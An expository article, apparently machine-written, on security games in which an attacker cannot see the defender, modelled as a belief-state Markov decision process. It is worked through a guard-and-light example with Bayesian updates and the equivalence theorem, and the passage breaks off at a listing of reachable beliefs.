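# Security games with an attacker who cannot see the defender: belief-state Markov decision processes and the cost of solving them

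## What does an attacker who cannot see the defender have to decide?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, checkpoints or patrols to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses a target or a moment to strike. Game theorists and computer scientists have used such models to place police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, assign air marshals to flights and plan coast guard patrols. Most of this work addresses the defender's decisions. The attacker's decisions are harder when the defender is out of sight. A thief outside a warehouse may know that a guard is there about two nights in three but not whether the guard is there tonight. The thief can look for signs, estimate how likely it is that the guard is there, and then decide whether to go in, keep waiting or go home.

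A belief is the attacker's estimate of what they cannot see, expressed as a probability distribution. An attacker who keeps a belief can treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time, with beliefs as its states. Building this model is fairly easy, but solving it takes a lot of computation because there are infinitely many beliefs.

### Targets, coverage and mixed strategies

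*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines a security game by a set of targets, a set of defensive resources, and four payoffs per target. These are the defender's and the attacker's payoffs from an attack on the target when at least one resource covers it, and their payoffs when none does. The only condition is that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

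A defender with fewer resources than targets cannot safely repeat one arrangement every day, since an attacker would learn it and strike elsewhere. So the defender randomises. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible actions, here over the possible arrangements of resources, and each day the defender draws one arrangement from it. Adding up the probabilities of all the arrangements that cover a given target gives that target's coverage probability, c. The attacker's expected payoff from striking there is then

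c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered).

The best-known case is the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The airport police cannot check every inbound road at all hours, and before 2007 they alternated their checkpoints in a pattern that a patient observer could work out. In August 2007 they began to use a program called ARMOR, which computes a mixed strategy and draws the schedule from it. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the method with three possible locations, A, B and C, and two checkpoints to place. A and B matter much more than C, so a likely strategy is to cover A and B together with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. An attacker who knows these figures can work out that A and B each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and C only 30% of the time, but still does not know where the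 checkpoints are on a particular morning.

### Commitment, and what the attacker is supposed to know

ARMOR uses a commitment (Stackelberg) model, in which the defender fixes a mixed strategy, the attacker learns it, and the attacker then chooses its best response. A defender can gain from committing to a strategy the attacker knows, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with a small abstract game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

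| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which pays one more than b whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays c, and the leader gets 1. Now let the leader commit to playing a and b with probability one half each. The follower expects 0.5 from either column, and by convention the model breaks such ties in the leader's favour, so the follower plays d and the leader gets 2.5 on average. (The convention costs little. A leader who leans very slightly towards b makes d strictly better for the follower.)

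The gain exists only if the follower knows the mixture. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual justification for assuming this in security games, which is that the attacker can watch the defender over a long period, learn how often each action occurs, and only then act. Korzhyk and colleagues call the assumption foundational, but note that some attackers may not bother with surveillance or may be unable to carry it out, for instance against undercover officers. Learning the strategy from a limited number of observations is a separate and large problem, and for now the attacker is assumed to know the strategy exactly.

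With that knowledge, and with one attack to make, the attacker calculates the expected payoff of each target and strikes where it is highest. Randomising gains the attacker nothing. What the defender is doing on the day doesn't matter either, because the model gives the attacker no chance to use that information. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) defend this feature in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*. They argue that an attack takes so much preparation that nobody can look at today's checkpoints and immediately drive through the gap; an attacker might observe for 20 days and strike a week later.

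That is plausible for a bombing at an airport and much less so for a burglary. *Patrolling security games* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2012) studies intruders who can wait outside a patrolled site for as long as they like. Such an attacker has to decide when to strike as well as where, so evidence about the defender's current location becomes valuable. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025), an attacker's strategy is much more complex than a choice of target, because it assigns either a target or an instruction to wait to every possible sequence of observations, with at most one attack allowed.

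### Three things the attacker may not know

"The attacker cannot see the defender" can mean several things, and arguments in this field often go wrong by running them together.

The attacker may not know the defender's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the defender chooses each action. At Los Angeles these probabilities are 70, 15 and 15 per cent.

An attacker who knows the defender's strategy may still not know the defender's present position or action, because a randomised strategy gives only the probability of each. If the defender never randomises, knowing the strategy is enough. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models a network defender who picks a fixed set of machines to protect, on the ground that organisations find randomised instructions hard to carry out. An attacker who learns this defender's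 plan also knows which machines are protected right now.

A defender's condition can be hidden even when the defender is visible. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) describes a drone that patrols a set of sites and must return to base to recharge. The attacker sees the drone's position at every step but has to infer its battery level from its movements, since a drone moving towards base is probably running low. Mareddy had not yet finished the experiments testing whether an attacker does better by making this inference.

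Finally, the attacker may not know the configuration of the system under attack, such as which software a server runs, which doors have alarms, or which route leads to the valuable machine. Even if the attacker once knew these details, they may have changed. Kouam and Rass include defenders who make earlier reconnaissance worthless by patching or reconfiguring components. Their paper also covers moving target defence, in which the defender repeatedly changes the system for this purpose.

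A defender's strategy may stay the same for months, a guard's position changes by the minute, and a configuration stays the same until somebody alters it. An attacker can be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another. In the intrusion game in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023), for example, each player works out a best response to a given strategy of the opponent while holding only a belief about the opponent's current state.

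### Decision processes with and without sight

The standard tool for choices that unfold over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it four components:

- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the player takes action a in state s;
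- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s.

"Markov" means that T and R depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In an MDP the player always sees the current state, even when the effects of an action are uncertain. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy maximises the expected total reward. In problems without a fixed end, analysts usually keep the total finite by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every period of delay.

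A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the same four components, but the player does not see the state. It therefore also has a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. After each action, the state changes and the player receives a noisy observation of the new state.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no special class of information-gathering actions. Any action may change the world, bring in information, or both, and the player weighs the two effects together. In their example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door scores 10, and opening the tiger door scores −100. Listening scores −1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. An agent with no idea where the tiger is expects −45 from opening a door,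 so listening is clearly better.

### The guard example

A security version of the tiger problem is small enough to solve by hand. A gate has one guard, who is either present or absent in each period. A light near the gate is on more often when the guard is present. The attacker knows all the numbers below but cannot see the guard.

| | Guard present | Guard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guard is present next period | 0.8 | 0.4 |
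| Probability that the light is on | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Payoff from striking | −10 | +10 |
| Payoff from leaving | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff from watching | −1 | −1 |

Each period the attacker strikes, leaves or watches. Striking and leaving end the game. If the attacker watches, the guard first moves or stays according to the top row, and then the attacker sees whether the light is on, which is evidence about the guard's current position. Payoffs are not discounted, so delay lowers the attacker's total only by the 1 subtracted for each look. Unlike the tiger, which stays behind its door while the agent listens, the guard keeps moving, so an old observation becomes weaker evidence of where the guard is now.

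At the start, the attacker believes that the guard is present with probability 2/3, the long-run share of periods with a guard. Departures and returns balance over time, so 0.2 times the share of periods with a guard equals 0.4 times the share without one. The guard is therefore present twice as often as absent.

If p is the probability that the guard is present, the expected reward for striking is −10p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 20p. This is positive only when p is below one half. At the initial belief it is about −3.3, so an attacker who had to decide immediately would leave and get 0.

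By comparison, an attacker who can see the guard faces an ordinary MDP. If the guard is absent, this attacker strikes at once and gains 10. If the guard is present, the attacker watches until the guard leaves, which happens with probability 0.2 in each period. This takes five looks on average, which lower the payoff by a total of 5, so the expected net payoff is 5. The guard is present at the start with probability 2/3, so the attacker's overall expected payoff is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10, or about 6.7.

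An attacker who sees only the light must end up somewhere between 0 and 6.7, depending on how well a sequence of lights substitutes for seeing the defender. The number of possible sequences doubles with every look, reaching 1,024 after ten, so a strategy written as a list with one entry per sequence soon becomes unmanageable.

### From a game to a one-player problem

The guard works for a defender who has aims and could in principle have chosen other rates. Yet the table has no row for the defender's choices. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove the general result that permits this omission. They work with stochastic games, which are like MDPs except that several players act in each state and their joint actions determine the payoffs and the next state. Suppose every other player uses a stationary strategy, one whose action probabilities depend only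 on the current state. Then the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. Writing d for the defender's action and π(d | s) for the probability that the defender takes it in state s, the attacker's transition function in that MDP is

T_π(s, a, s′) = Σ_d T(s, a, d, s′) × π(d | s),

and the same averaging gives the reward function. The opponent has become part of the environment, a source of chance with known probabilities.

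In the guard example, when the guard is at the gate, the defender keeps the guard there with probability 0.8 and sends the guard elsewhere with probability 0.2. The guard is absent next period exactly when the defender sends the guard elsewhere, so averaging over the two orders gives a probability of 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 of moving from present to absent. The transition probabilities now include the defender's strategy.

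The scheme also covers defenders with longer memories, such as a guard who never stays away for more than three periods in a row. Zhu and Lin show that if the other players' actions depend on the last K steps, adding those steps to the state makes the remaining player's problem an MDP again. They also prove that this player always has a best response that involves no randomising, so an attacker facing a fixed strategy, unlike the defender, does not need to be unpredictable.

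The attacker at the gate cannot see the state, but averaging over the guard's fixed strategy produces the same transition and reward functions as if he could. His blindness enters through the observation function, here the probabilities of the light, and the result is a POMDP with one player. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) studies a computer intrusion game with the roles reversed, in which the attacker has full information and the defender has a partial view. Against a fixed opponent, the attacker finds a best response by solving an MDP, while the defender has to solve a POMDP.

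A POMDP can also model an attacker who does not know the defender's strategy. Zhu and Lin consider an opponent who picks one of several strategies before play begins and keeps to it, while the other player knows only the probability of each. The opponent's strategy is then a hidden part of the state that never changes. If an attacker did not know whether the gate had a diligent guard or a lazy one, the problem would have four hidden states, because either guard could be present or absent, and the attacker would still be the only player.

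All of this assumes that the defender's strategy stays fixed while the attacker decides. If the defender notices the attacker watching and changes the rates in a way the attacker has not modelled, the transition probabilities in the table will be wrong, and a policy computed from them may send the attacker to the gate at the worst time.

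## How does the attacker turn observations into a belief?

Each time the attacker at the gate looks at the light, the probability that the guard is there changes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact new value. To use it, the attacker must know how likely the light is to be on or off in each situation. That depends partly on what the defender does, so the model must include the defender's strategy before any updating can start.

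### Folding the defender's strategy into the model

For an attacker who sees the state, it is enough to average the transition probabilities over the defender's possible actions. An attacker who cannot see the state also needs the probability of each observation, and an observation may depend on the defender's action as well as on the new state. The average therefore has to cover both at once. Write s for the hidden state, a for the attacker's action, d for the defender's action, s′ for the next state and o for the observation. Then

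P_π(s′, o | s, a) = Σ_d π(d | s) × T(s, a, d, s′) × O(s′, a, d, o).

For each action the defender might take, the formula multiplies the probability of that action, the probability that the world then moves to s′, and the probability that the attacker then observes o. Hammar and Alpcan use the same average in *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, for games in which one player sees the state and the other holds only a belief.

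Averaging the transitions and the observations separately can lose information. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin each period to decide whether to send a guard to the gate, and a lamp in the control room is on exactly when the guard is sent. An attacker who can see the lamp knows whether the guard is at the gate. The joint average preserves this link by assigning probability one half to "guard present, lamp on" and one half to "guard absent, lamp off". Separate averages also give the guard and the lamp probability one half each, but treat them as independent, so the attacker would learn nothing about the guard from seeing the lamp.

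The light in the guard example depends only on where the guard is, so the joint probabilities are products. If the guard is present now, the probability that the guard is present and the light is on next period is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other three combinations have probabilities 0.08 (present, off), 0.06 (absent, on) and 0.14 (absent, off).

A defender's rule may also depend on the past. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) represents a finite-memory strategy as a machine that has a finite set of memory values, a starting value, a rule that updates the value after each observation, and a rule that sets the probabilities of the next action from the current value and observation. Pairing the states of the game with the memory values gives the other player a POMDP. A blind attacker cannot see the memory either, so the memory becomes part of the hidden state.

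Suppose a guard follows the table but never stays away for more than three periods in a row. "Absent" must now be split into three states, for the first, second and third period of an absence. The guard returns with probability 0.4 after the first or second and with certainty after the third. Two attackers could both be sure that the guard is away, while one puts the probability of a return next period at 0.4 and the other knows that the guard will return. To capture this difference, an attacker needs a belief over all four states, not just over "present" and "absent".

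### Prediction and correction

Let b(s) be the attacker's current probability that the hidden state is s. The update has two steps.

In the prediction step, the attacker works out where the defender is likely to be next, before looking:

b⁻(s′) = Σ_s b(s) × T_π(s, a, s′).

In the correction step, the attacker looks, observes o, and applies Bayes' rule. The probability of s′ given o is the probability of o given s′, times the predicted probability of s′, divided by the overall probability of o:

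b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × b⁻(s′) / P(o | b, a), where P(o | b, a) = Σ_s″ O(s″, a, o) × b⁻(s″).

The denominator is the normalising constant, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability the attacker assigned to this observation just before making it. If the observation also depends on the defender's action, the two steps merge and the numerator becomes Σ_s b(s) × P_π(s′, o | s, a).

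In the guard example, the attacker starts with a probability of 2/3 that the guard is present. The predicted probability for the next step is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 2/3, unchanged because the guard is present 2/3 of the time in the long run. The attacker's updated belief then depends on the light, as follows.

| | Guard present | Guard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.600 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.100 | 0.7 |
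| Light off | 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067 | 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.233 | 0.3 |

If the light is on, the new belief is 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, and if it is off, 0.067/0.3 = 2/9. Weighted by the probabilities of the two observations, these average 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 2/9 = 0.6 + 0.067 = 2/3, which equals the prediction. This holds in every model, because summing the joint probabilities over all observations gives the predicted probability of each state. The attacker therefore cannot expect a look to move the belief in a particular direction. The look is useful because the best action depends on the result. A strike has an expected payoff of about −7.1 at a belief of 6/7 and about 5.6 at 2/9.

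A second look gives four possible histories.

| First light, second light | Probability | Belief that the guard is present | Expected payoff from striking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 0.522 | 0.897 | −7.9 |
| on, off | 0.178 | 0.292 | 4.2 |
| off, on | 0.178 | 0.742 | −4.8 |
| off, off | 0.122 | 0.120 | 7.6 |

The middle two rows contain the same evidence, one light on and one off, but the beliefs are far apart. The more recent light counts for more because the guard may have moved since the first look. The earlier light still matters, which is why the beliefs differ between the two rows that end in "off".

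Failing to see something can also be strong evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If it doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although all it has observed is the absence of the goal. A burglar who keeps expecting a patrol that doesn't come can reason in the same way.

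Updating the belief takes little arithmetic with two states but can take a lot with many, because the prediction step considers every move from every state to every other. According to Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, the number of multiplications is proportional to the square of the number of states, and also to the number of the opponent's actions when the update has to average over the opponent's strategy. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, consider a network of K servers, each either compromised or safe, which has 2^K states. With twenty servers, there are about a million states and each update takes about a trillion multiplications. They therefore estimate the belief from a random sample of states, using a particle filter.

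### Why the rest of the history can be thrown away

The attacker's history is everything they have done and observed so far. It gets longer with every look, while the belief in the guard example remains a single number. The attacker can replace the history with the belief without losing any information about what follows, because two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for all later events. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

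The proof is short. Take two histories, h and k, that both lead to belief b, and suppose the attacker takes action a after each. After history h, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the attacker observes o is

P(s′, o | h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h) × P_π(s′, o | s, a) = Σ_s b(s) × P_π(s′, o | s, a).

The right-hand side contains b but not h, so history k gives the same number. Summing over s′ gives the probability of observation o, which is therefore the same after both histories. Dividing by that probability gives the new belief, so the two attackers still share a belief after the same action and observation. The argument repeats for every later period, so any plan for the future gives each sequence of observations the same probability after h as after k. The expected rewards are also the same, since the expected reward of an action a is Σ_s b(s) × R(s, a).

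The first equality relies on two facts. First, given the current state, the past has no further effect on what happens next, which is why the hidden state had to include the defender's memory. Second, the attacker chooses actions from the history alone, so the choice adds no evidence about the state. A consequence for games, shown in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023), is that a player facing fixed and known strategies has an optimal strategy that depends only on the belief at each time.

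The attacker needs the whole probability distribution over states. Kaelbling and colleagues consider keeping only the most probable state but reject this, because a player must also account for their uncertainty. The guard is most probably absent after both "on, off" and "off, off", but a strike is worth 4.2 after the first and 7.6 after the second.

### A wrong starting belief

The proof shows that, if the model is right, the belief contains everything relevant in the history. The attacker has to supply a starting belief (the prior), the defender's strategy and the observation probabilities. Errors in the prior usually do the least harm.

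Suppose one attacker starts with a probability of 0.1 that the guard is present and another starts with 0.99, and both then see the light on three times. Their beliefs go to 0.70 and 0.92, then 0.86 and 0.91, then 0.90 and 0.91. The beliefs converge because of the prediction step. Seeing the light on multiplies both attackers' odds by 3, and seeing it off divides both by 7, so the correction step leaves the ratio of their odds unchanged. Prediction brings the two beliefs closer together, because the guard may have moved, regardless of what each attacker believed before.

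Control theorists call this filter stability, and *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) surveys the conditions for it. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, prove that the average gap between a wrongly started belief and the correct one shrinks each period by at least a factor

K = (1 − δ_T) × (3 − 2δ_O).

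Here δ_T measures how much the next-state probabilities from different states overlap, and δ_O does the same for the observation probabilities. In the guard example, δ_T = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and δ_O = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so K = 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. The theorem therefore guarantees an average reduction of at least 12% per look. The gap in the example above shrank much faster, from 0.89 to under 0.01 in three looks.

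The theorem does not guarantee this when the hidden state never changes, because δ_T is then 0 and K is at least 1. Observations can still correct the prior in that case, unless the prior gave the true state zero probability, since zero times any likelihood is zero. An attacker who is certain at the start that the gate has a lazy guard will remain certain after any number of diligent patrols. The convergence results in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* therefore require that the assumed prior does not exclude anything the true prior allows.

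With continuous states, a prior that is almost right can also lead to a lasting extra loss, as Kara and Yüksel (2018) show with a small example in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor reports the state correctly half the time and otherwise reports 0, and the player's loss is the squared error in guessing the state. The best policy has an average loss of 1/6. Now suppose the player wrongly believes that the lower value is 1/n instead of 0, where n is large. The player then takes a reading of 0 as a certain sensor failure, although it usually means that the state is 0, and guesses about 1/2. As n grows, 1/n gets closer to 0, but the average loss approaches 3/16 instead of 1/6. Kara and Yüksel also prove that, under mild conditions, the extra loss vanishes if the prior converges in a stricter sense,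 where the largest error in the probability of any event goes to zero. With a fixed, finite list of states, such as present and absent, getting the probabilities nearly right is enough.

### A wrong model of the defender

A mistake about the defender's strategy enters the calculation again at every look, so new evidence does not wash it out.

Suppose the attacker uses the table, but the defender has changed the rota so that the guard is present with probability 0.9 in every period, wherever they were before. The light works as before. The attacker sees it off, computes a belief of 2/9 that the guard is present, and expects a payoff of 5.6 from a strike. The true probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.07), or about 0.56, so the strike has an average payoff of −1.25. If the light is off for a second period, the computed belief falls to 0.12, but the true probability stays at 0.56 because earlier periods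 carry no information about the current one under the new rota.

The attacker can get some warning from the normalising constants. The attacker expected the light to be off in about 30% of periods, but it is off in 16%. Over 30 looks, the attacker would expect about 9 dark periods and see about 5, which might well make a careful attacker suspicious but is far from proof. An attacker who plans to strike in the first dark period will collect less evidence than that.

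Demirci and colleagues put a limit on the damage. If ε is the largest average error that a single update with the wrong model can add, then

average gap next period ≤ K × (average gap now) + ε.

When K is below 1, old errors fade as new ones are added, and the gap settles at no more than ε/(1 − K). This bound can be very loose. Suppose the guard stays with probability 0.82 instead of the assumed 0.8. The general theorem's formulas give ε ≤ 0.04 and K = 0.924, so the long-run gap is at most 0.53, which is nearly useless for a probability. Working directly with the two update rules gives a limit of about 0.09. Small mistakes about this guard therefore do little harm, but the general theorem's bound is too loose to show it.

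The attacker needs to know a lot to form a correct belief. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition*, each player's belief update takes the opponent's current strategy as a known input. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a system that computes beliefs to help a language model plan, acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold when the probability model is wrong, and that classical planners have the same weakness. An attacker who is merely uncertain about some of the probabilities can add them to the hidden state, as with the diligent and lazy guards. This makes the belief larger, and the exact calculation is intractable unless the list of possible strategies is finite or the prior has a mathematically convenient form.

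Errors in the observation probabilities are most dangerous when they produce false certainty. In a two-state example adapted from Demirci and colleagues, a guard is either at a gate all night or away all night. In reality, the light is always on when the guard is there, and on by accident 5% of the time when the guard is away. The attacker assumes that the light fails 5% of the time when the guard is there and is never on when the guard is away. The two models look very similar, but an attacker who starts with even odds and sees the light on once concludes that the guard is certainly there, when the true chance that the guard is away is 0.05/1.05, or nearly 5%. That certainty is permanent because the guard's state never changes. If the guard is in fact away, the light will be off for 95% of the night, and the attacker will explain each dark period as another failure of the light.

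### When the impossible happens

Sometimes the attacker observes something to which the model gave probability zero. The normalising constant is then zero, and the update becomes zero divided by zero. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) notes that a zero denominator means the current belief rules out what the player has just observed. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) leaves the update undefined in this case. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the equilibrium concept that Hammar uses, does not specify the belief in this case either, because it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only after histories that have positive probability.

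In the guard example, no observation has probability zero, because the light is on with a probability between 0.54 and 0.78 after any belief. An observation can have probability zero with the guard who never stays away for more than three periods, if the attacker also assumes that the light is always on when the guard is present. Three dark periods in a row then mean that the guard has just finished the third period of an absence, so the guard must be back next time and the light must be on. If the light is off, part of the model is false, and the formula does not show which part.

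The usual precaution is to give every supposedly impossible event a small probability instead of zero from the start. Suppose the guard fails to return on time with probability 0.01, and the light fails with the same probability. For simplicity, suppose also that after three dark periods the attacker is still sure the guard has been away for exactly three. After a fourth, the possibility that the guard is present and the light has failed has relative weight 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The light is off in 70% of periods when the guard is this late, so the possibility that the guard is still absent has relative weight 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The attacker's belief that the guard is present is about 0.59. If the guard is late with probability only 0.001, the same observation gives a belief of 0.93. The update is now well defined, but the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of two small probabilities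 that the attacker has probably never been able to measure.

An attacker who did not take this precaution can recompute the belief from the recorded history under a different model, or restart from a broad prior such as the long-run shares. Restarting is safer when the guard moves often, because the old evidence would soon have become irrelevant. Recomputing requires the full history, which the sufficiency proof showed the attacker could discard.

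## Why can the belief be treated as the state of a Markov decision process?

The state of a Markov decision process must be visible to the player, and together with the chosen action it must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The guard's position cannot be the state because the attacker cannot see it. The attacker's full history of actions and observations could be, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) starts from an MDP whose states are complete histories. That model is correct but awkward, because no state ever occurs twice. The belief also meets both requirements, since the attacker can compute it and, by the sufficiency proof, needs nothing else from the history.

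### Building the belief MDP

The belief MDP has the same four components as any other MDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues construct each of them from the POMDP.

The states of this Markov decision process are the beliefs. In the guard example, a belief is a single number p, the probability that the guard is present, so the state space is the interval from 0 to 1. With three hidden states it is a triangle, with four a tetrahedron, and with n an (n − 1)-dimensional simplex. At each corner, the player is certain of the hidden state. The guard example also needs a "game over" state, which the attacker can see and in which nothing more happens.

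The belief MDP has the same actions as the POMDP: strike, leave or watch. The lecture notes *Problems with Partial Information* add the condition that the available actions must not depend on the hidden state, because otherwise the player would not know which actions were allowed.

Its reward is the expected reward under the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) × R(s, a).

At belief p, the reward ρ is 10 − 20p for striking, 0 for leaving and −1 for watching. If the belief is computed from a correct model, ρ is the true average payoff, because the belief matches the true frequencies. For example, the guard is present on two in nine of the occasions when the attacker's belief is 2/9. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward looks odd, as though the player earned something merely by believing that things were going well. That objection is fair when the model is wrong, as with the outdated rota.

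Its transition function gives the probability of moving from one belief to another. Write U(b, a, o) for the belief that Bayes' rule produces from b after action a and observation o. Then

τ(b, a, b′) = Σ P(o | b, a), summed over every observation o for which U(b, a, o) = b′.

From a belief of 2/3, watching leads to a belief of 6/7 with probability 0.7 and to 2/9 with probability 0.3. The sum over observations matters when several of them lead to the same belief. If the light were broken and came on half the time wherever the guard was, both "on" and "off" would leave the attacker's belief at 2/3, so that transition would have probability 1.

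*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that all the chance in this process comes from the next observation, because the belief update is deterministic. The same paper warns that some MDPs with beliefs as their states have a best policy that is not the best policy for any POMDP. For instance, a model could reward the attacker for being certain, with a high reward at both ends of the interval and a low one in the middle. No table of payoffs by hidden state can produce this reward, because such a table always makes ρ linear in the belief.

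### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The value function V gives the best expected payoff attainable from each belief. The Bellman equation defines it by comparing the actions available now, each followed by the best possible play:

V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ × Σ_o P(o | b, a) × V(U(b, a, o)) ],

where γ is the discount factor. It is the usual MDP equation with beliefs in place of states and a sum over observations in place of a sum over next states.

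For the guard example, the predicted probability that the guard will be present next period is 0.4 + 0.4p. The light will therefore be on with probability 0.54 + 0.24p and off with probability 0.46 − 0.24p, and the equation becomes

V(p) = max { 10 − 20p, 0, −1 + (0.54 + 0.24p) × V(p_on) + (0.46 − 0.24p) × V(p_off) },

with p_on = (6 + 6p)/(9 + 4p) and p_off = (2 + 2p)/(23 − 12p).

The three entries are the payoffs from striking, leaving and watching. V appears on both sides, so the equation does not directly give its value. One way to start is to limit the number of looks. An attacker with belief 2/3 who may not look leaves and gets 0. With one look, the attacker can watch, then strike if the light is off and leave if it is on, which is worth −1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5.56, or about 0.67. With two looks, the value rises to about 0.71, because it is barely worth looking again after a first "on".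 Watching always has a reward of −1, so any benefit from a look comes from the values of the beliefs it may lead to.

When γ is below 1, exactly one bounded function satisfies the Bellman equation. The standard reason, given by Hauskrecht, is that if any two guesses at V are put into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses, so repeated substitution brings every guess to the same function. The guard example has no discounting, but the charge for watching has the same effect. The payoff from a strike is at most 10, so an attacker who looks more than ten times on average would do better to leave at once. Very long waits therefore contribute nothing to the best payoff, and the equation again has only one bounded solution.

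### The equivalence theorem

Hauskrecht credits the use of beliefs as states to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The theorem applies to a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, and with either a fixed number of periods or a discount factor below 1. For every starting belief, the best expected payoff over all policies that may use the whole history equals the best expected payoff in the belief MDP. A best policy for the belief MDP, applied to the belief the player computes, is also a best policy for the POMDP. Krishnamurthy's *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states the version for a fixed number of periods and adds that some best policy never randomises.

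The proof has to show that neither kind of policy can do better than the other.

A player who knows the history can compute the belief and follow any belief policy, so any belief policy defines a history policy. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2019) give the general form of this translation in *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. The two policies have the same expected reward because, given the history, the expected reward in period t is ρ(b_t, a_t), and averaging over all histories gives the POMDP's expected reward. The best history policy is therefore at least as good as the best belief policy.

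Showing that a belief policy can match any history policy takes more work, because a history policy can treat two histories differently even when they lead to the same belief. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the light at the gate is red or green each time it is on. Both colours move the belief from 2/3 to 6/7, where a strike has an expected payoff of −7.1. An attacker who strikes after green and leaves after red therefore averages about −3.6 when the light is on. A belief policy can get the same average by striking with probability one half at 6/7.

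The same construction works for any history policy. In each period t, and for each belief b that can arise, let the belief policy choose action a with the probability that the history policy would choose a, averaged over all histories that lead to b in period t. We claim that the pair (belief, action) then has the same probabilities under both policies in every period.

1. In the first period, both policies start from the same belief and choose each action with the same probability.
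2. Suppose the claim holds in period t. Given the belief and action in that period, the next belief has probabilities τ(b, a, ·) whatever else the history contains. The belief in period t + 1 therefore has the same probabilities under both policies.
3. By construction, both policies then choose each action equally often at each belief, so the claim holds in period t + 1.

The expected reward in each period depends only on the belief and the action, so each history policy has a corresponding belief policy with the same expected reward in every period and in total. The best value over belief policies therefore equals the best value over history policies.

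The matching policy may randomise, but the player gains nothing by doing so, because one of the actions in a mixture is always at least as good as the mixture. The matching policy may also depend on the date, but a best policy can ignore it. With discounting and no final period, the player faces the same problem whenever the belief is the same, whatever the date.

*Problems with Partial Information* reaches the same conclusion by working backwards. In the last period, the best payoff is an expected reward, so it depends on the history only through the belief. If this is true in one period, it is also true in the period before, because the belief also determines the probabilities of the next observation and the next belief.

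### Two positions become an interval

The theorem removes the hidden state but does not make the problem smaller. The guard has two possible positions, while the belief MDP has a state for every number between 0 and 1. Saldi and colleagues note that the belief space is uncountable even when the original problem is finite. Krishnamurthy remarks that the Bellman equation must then hold at every point of an uncountable set, so writing it down does not give a practical way to solve it.

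An attacker who starts from one known belief can reach far fewer beliefs, because each action taken from a belief leads to only finitely many next beliefs (*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, 2020). We can therefore list the beliefs reachable after one look, then after two, and so on, so the set of all reachable beliefs is countable. The first two levels for the guard example are below, with the probability of each light in brackets.

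```
2/3
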